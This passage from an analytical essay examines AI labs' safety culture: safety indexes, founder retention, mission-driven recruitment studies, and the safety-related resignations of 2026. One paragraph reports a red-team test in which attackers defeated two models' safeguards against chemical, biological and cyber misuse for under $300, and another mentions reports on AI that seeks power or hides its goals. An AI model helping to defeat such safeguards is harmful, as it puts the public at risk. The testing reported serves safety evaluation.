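The influence of reputation is harder to remove, because the reviewers know which company they are grading, decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, and keep their individual grades confidential. They might grade a company more leniently if it is known for its safety work. Axios notes that several of them have strong concerns about advanced AI, so a lab whose leaders talk about extinction may seem more serious to them than one whose leaders don't.

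The same concerns could also make them harder on Anthropic. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, where Calvin works. Another, Stuart Russell, said that companies now planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so" (quoted in the online summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, 2026).

The reviewers received their evidence in early June 2026, before OpenAI's pause over Astra, Anthropic's delayed training run and Anthropic's draft federal bill. The next edition will be the first to take these events into account.

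Researchers can avoid most of these problems by testing the models directly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one such test on 1 December. It checks whether models refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, while still answering harmless ones. The test measures only how a model responds, so it cannot show whether a company would delay a release or listen to its safety staff.

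In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but an attacker could defeat those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. The results support Amodei's claim that Anthropic's biological safeguards are strict, though OpenAI's held too. Google did poorly for a company whose score in that month's safety index was about three times xAI's.

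## Founders, recruits and departures

There are few AI labs, but other industries provide larger samples of founders and recruits. One such sample is a group of young technology companies whose founders described the kind of workplace they had set out to build.

### How long a founder's plan lasts

In 1994 and 1995, researchers from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies visited technology firms in Silicon Valley, typically about six years old. They asked a founder of each firm what organizational model the founder had originally had in mind, and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) sorted the answers by what was supposed to keep people at the firm, how the firm chose them and how it controlled their work. About 70% of founders had described one of five models, or something close to one.

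| Model | Why people stay | Whom the firm hires | What keeps work on track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | People with great long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Engineering | Challenging work | People with the right skills for the task | Colleagues and culture |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | People who fit the firm's values | Colleagues and culture |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | People with the right skills for the role | Formal procedures |
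| Autocracy | Money | People with the right skills for the task | Direct supervision |

A lab that recruits people who believe in its mission most closely resembles the commitment model, which only 13% of the founders had in mind.

Firms still led by a founder were much more likely to have kept the founder's model. Among these firms, 57% had kept all three features and 12% had changed at least two. Among firms with a chief executive from outside the founding group, 23% had kept all three and 40% had changed at least two. Part of this gap may be artificial, because a founder who was still chief executive could have answered both questions and remembered the past as more like the present than it was.

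Firms that changed their model lost more staff. In the simplest version of Baron and colleagues' calculation, the square root of a firm's annual percentage turnover is about 2.59, plus 0.66 for each of the model's three features that changed. A firm that kept all three would lose about 2.59² = 6.7% of its staff a year, and one that changed all three would lose (2.59 + 3 × 0.66)² = 20.9%. The difference is 14.2 points, but they report only 3.9 because they squared 3 × 0.66 on its own.

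Most of the people who left seem to have been early staff. Each changed feature was associated with a fall of 4.6 percentage points in the share of employees who had been there five years or more, and a rise of 5.1 points in the share who had arrived within six months. Baron and colleagues call this "old guard disenchantment", though they had no direct records of who left. Replacing the chief executive made no clear difference to turnover once they accounted for changes in the model. Staff may even have reacted worse to a change when the original chief executive stayed on to make it, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

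Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, followed the firms until 2001. Changing the model roughly tripled a firm's risk of failing at any given time, though only 28 of the 154 firms in this analysis failed, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 1.2 to nine times. None of the firms founded on the commitment model failed. Among the 42 firms that went public during the study, those that had changed their model without bringing in an outside chief executive grew in market value about 5% a month more slowly. Over three years that would compound to a nearly sixfold difference, which a change in hiring philosophy alone seems unlikely to explain.

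The researchers could not determine when the changes happened, so in some firms high turnover may have come first. The results still make it plausible that founders have a lasting influence on a company and that abandoning their approach harms it. But the study measured how a firm treats its employees, not how it treats everyone else. A lab could keep hiring for shared values, and keep its staff very happy, while those values shifted from staying behind the frontier to leading it.

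### What a good cause does to recruits

The economists Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a real data-collection company to test whether a social mission attracts better workers, and hired 170 part-time workers in 12 American cities. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes the experiment. Everyone saw the same job advertisement. The company then emailed those who enquired, telling some that the work was data entry and others that it was data entry to help underprivileged children. It also offered some people $11 an hour and others $15.

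Mentioning the children increased the number of people interested in the job by 26%. Offering a 36% higher wage increased it by 33%, so the mission attracted almost as many people as a large pay rise. The recruits who had read about the children also analysed images faster and worked longer hours. Women became about 40% more productive, while men did more accurate work but not more of it. This advantage may come partly from who applied and partly from how the message made people feel about the job.

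List and Fatemeh Momeni found in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* that advertising a company's good works can also lead more workers to cheat. They hired more than 1,500 people online to transcribe images. According to Chicago Booth, they paid part of the wage in advance to make cheating tempting. A worker could take the money and leave, or falsely report that an image was unreadable. Some workers also read that the company would give money to UNICEF's education programmes. The number of workers who shirked was 24% higher when the company advertised its good works.

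List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, with the job itself as the good deed. In an earlier version of the study, cheating was most common when the message described the donation as made on the workers' behalf, which let them take some credit for it. Cheating rose further when the company cut wages to pay for the donation. It rose by 25% when the company diverted 5% of the wage and by 53% when it diverted 29%, though resentment over lower pay could explain much of that increase.

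Burbano and Chiles (2018) found the opposite in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*. They hired online workers to make market research calls and report what happened. The workers did not know that the researchers owned the telephone numbers and could see which calls they had made. Each worker was supposed to leave five voicemails, and those who had read about the employer's social responsibility misreported 0.65 fewer on average. Signing an honour code had a similar effect, reducing misreported voicemails by 0.54. In a separate survey of about 200 full-time employees, people said they would feel worse about lying to an employer that did good, but the social responsibility message influenced only those who believed it.

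Burbano and Chiles point out that List and Momeni's main effect was statistically significant only with the "on behalf of all workers" wording, which few real companies would use. But they found that workers who volunteered for charities lied more. Moral licensing may therefore depend on whether people credit the good deed to themselves or to their employer.

That condition is worrying for AI labs, since many of their employees regard taking the job as a good deed in itself. But the experiments involved short jobs for strangers, and the cheating harmed the employer. They don't show that a researcher who believes in a lab's mission will be careless with the public's safety. The recruitment result applies more readily to AI labs, because a lab with a convincing mission can presumably hire people who wouldn't come for money alone.

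### Which founders are still there

Founders have stayed at some AI labs far more than at others. The dates matter because reliable counts are not equally recent.

| Lab | Founded | Founders | Still there | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | 3 | 2 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 11 | 3 | 2025 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | 7 | 7 | October 2026 |
| xAI | 2023 | 12 | 1 | March 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | 3 | 2 | July 2025 |

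Younger labs have had less time to lose people, so it is fairer to compare labs at the same age. By its fifth anniversary, OpenAI had lost about half of its founders, while Anthropic had lost none by the same age. xAI lost a larger share than either in less than three years. According to *xAI*, a running list of headlines from the Chinese news outlet DoNews, all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left by 30 March 2026, and Musk dissolved xAI as a separate company in May.

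Safety branding does not explain this pattern well, because OpenAI had a safety brand and still lost most of its founders. Many founders left for ordinary reasons. Andrej Karpathy left OpenAI to work on self-driving cars at Tesla, and one of xAI's founders left because of Lyme disease. Anthropic's founders had already worked together at OpenAI and chosen each other, which may matter more than their mission. They also had a strong financial reason to stay until the company sold shares to the public, so the next few years will be a better test of their loyalty.

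The best public figures on ordinary employees come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's job histories. Its *State of Talent Report* (2025) put two-year retention at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

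Retention at OpenAI was thus much closer to Meta's than to Anthropic's. The figures for moves probably exaggerate Anthropic's appeal, because it was the smaller company. If one lab has 4,000 engineers and another has 1,000, and 1% of each group moves to the other lab, forty people join the smaller lab and ten join the larger one, even though engineers at both are equally likely to move. Anthropic was also hiring quickly, and its rising value gave employees a reason to wait for their shares. All these figures predate the disputes of 2026.

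Individual moves can be just as hard to interpret. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But he said OpenAI's leaders had supported such work, and he left Anthropic after six months.

### Disputes that start new companies

Fear of Google's lead in AI helped persuade Musk and others to found OpenAI. Five years later, a group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites former employees who thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and didn't deserve to be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of Nolan's sources said that personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei also contributed to the departures.

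Sutskever repeated the pattern in June 2024, when he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy a month after leaving OpenAI. The company promised to build a safe superintelligence and to sell nothing until then, so that commercial pressure would not distort its work. Less than a year later, investors valued it at $32 billion. Meta tried to buy the company and, when that failed, hired Gross.

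When a safety dispute ends with employees leaving to start a new company, the old lab loses the people most likely to object to its next decision, and there is one more company trying to build the same technology. The founders usually argue that a careful competitor is better than none. They may be right, but their company needs money, customers and powerful models to stay in business, so it faces many of the same pressures as the old lab.

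Some people who leave AI labs check the labs instead of competing with them. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, whose model evaluation project became METR. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. These organizations do not directly add to the competition between labs, but the labs decide how much access to give them.

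### From studying the risk to working at a lab

The labs also recruit people known for studying the dangers of AI. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and that came to rank AI among the most neglected risks.

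Joe Carlsmith is a prominent recent recruit to Anthropic. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, where he joined and later led a team that investigated how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He also wrote reports there on AI systems that might seek power or hide their real goals. In November 2025 he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design Claude's character and its "constitution", a document that sets out how the model should think and behave. The post also discusses whether people who care about safety should work at companies like Anthropic. Carlsmith disclosed that he had shown it to communications staff at both organizations before publishing, but said he was speaking only for himself.

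Someone in Carlsmith's new job can help decide how a model should behave, rather than only recommend it from outside. People who defend such moves add that the lab will fill the post anyway, perhaps with someone who cares less about safety. But talented, well-known staff help a lab attract investors and more recruits, and they may gradually adopt its view of its competitors, as Zarkesh says he did.

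Whether safety staff can delay a model's release by resigning depends largely on whether the lab's safety rules really bind it. If a lab will not release a model without good safeguards, the people who build them reduce the danger but also make the release possible, so the lab would have to wait if they left. If the lab would release the model regardless, their departure would only make the release more dangerous. The case for leaving is therefore strongest at a lab that keeps its promises, which is also where a conscientious person would most like to work. Several labs have weakened their promises to pause, so resigning in the hope of forcing a delay is riskier than it was in 2023.

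### The resignations of 2026

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Turner left Google DeepMind in June over its Pentagon agreement. By mid-August OpenAI had lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist and former head of mission alignment; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. Axios listed these four departures without giving reasons, so they shouldn't all be counted as protests.

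Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted far more attention. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Coxon, a researcher, warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. Evidently, people who leave and people who stay can agree that the danger is large but disagree about whether working at Anthropic reduces it.

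By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). On 8 October, in the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded employees to quit all frontier labs, including those that brand themselves as safe.

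On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build better AI systems. Coxon spoke to the crowd. In New York that day, Daniela Amodei told the audience at the Nasdaq that Anthropic was unlike other technology companies, largely because of its "safety-first" culture.

Nolan spoke to three former employees and two other people who know the company, and reports that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep this culture as it grew past 5,000 employees. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company remained true to its vision and still wanted to make labs compete on safety. Five sources are too few to represent the whole staff, but some dilution is almost inevitable at that size. If, for example, 80% of the first 500 employees and 30% of the next 4,500 had joined mainly because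 of safety, the share would fall from 80% to 35% even if nobody left.

Adler told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knew thought it was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Researchers could believe this even if they considered Anthropic careful. Someone who expects that whichever lab builds superintelligence first will lose control of it would say the same about any lab that was ahead.

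### Drift, or staff who expect more

A resignation over safety may mean that a lab has become worse, or that it hired the sort of person who resigns over safety. Suppose two labs of 5,000 people weaken the same policy in the same way. At one lab, 1,000 employees joined mainly because of safety, and at the other only 100 did. If 1% of these employees resign publicly, the first lab has ten resignations and the second has one, although both labs behaved identically. Meta and xAI have had few famous resignations over extreme risks, but that shouldn't be taken as a sign of good conduct.

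Baron and colleagues faced a similar problem in explaining why firms that changed their model lost staff. They reasoned that the longest-serving staff should leave if the firm had really changed, and the newest should leave if they had joined because of an outdated reputation. OpenAI's losses in 2026 fit the first explanation better, since Achiam and Agarwal had both worked there since at least 2020, although Bakalar was new. The evidence from Anthropic is mixed, since Zarkesh stayed for less than two years but the founders have all remained. However, the founders made the changes that other people object to, so their staying is little evidence either way on whether the company has drifted.

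What a departing employee alleges also matters. Leike's complaint about computing power and Zarkesh's account of Anthropic's changing aims are good evidence of drift, because both are specific and other sources partly confirm them. Coxon's criticism applied to OpenAI as well as Anthropic, so it is mainly an objection to the AI race and cannot show that Anthropic has declined further than its competitors. Robinson's description of a broken culture is more specific to one company but harder for outsiders to check.

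### After they go

Departures have changed the labs' conduct most clearly when the change required little sacrifice. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened in its exit papers to cancel departing employees' shares unless they promised never to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, had refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never actually taken back anyone's shares. Within days the company began releasing former employees from the promise, which made it easier for later critics to speak but did not delay any model.

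Companies usually kept a disputed decision when it was worth more to them. OpenAI did not rebuild the Superalignment team after its leaders resigned, and Google kept its Pentagon agreement after Turner left. Google had yielded to employees over Project Maven in 2018, but far more of them objected then, and the contract mattered less to its business.

The threat of further departures may influence a company more than the departures themselves. If Freedman is right that more researchers would have left OpenAI without the Astra pause, the staff who stayed had some influence over the company's most costly safety decision. Anthropic also slowed slightly in the months around Coxon's resignation, but it was facing a stock-market listing and many other critics, so nobody can say how much he contributed.

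People who leave can tell the public things it would not otherwise learn, and much of what outsiders know about the labs' internal disputes comes from them. But they give up their influence on later decisions. At Anthropic, departures could also weaken the company's formal governance, because the employees who remain may be the Long-Term Benefit Trust's last protection against the founders.
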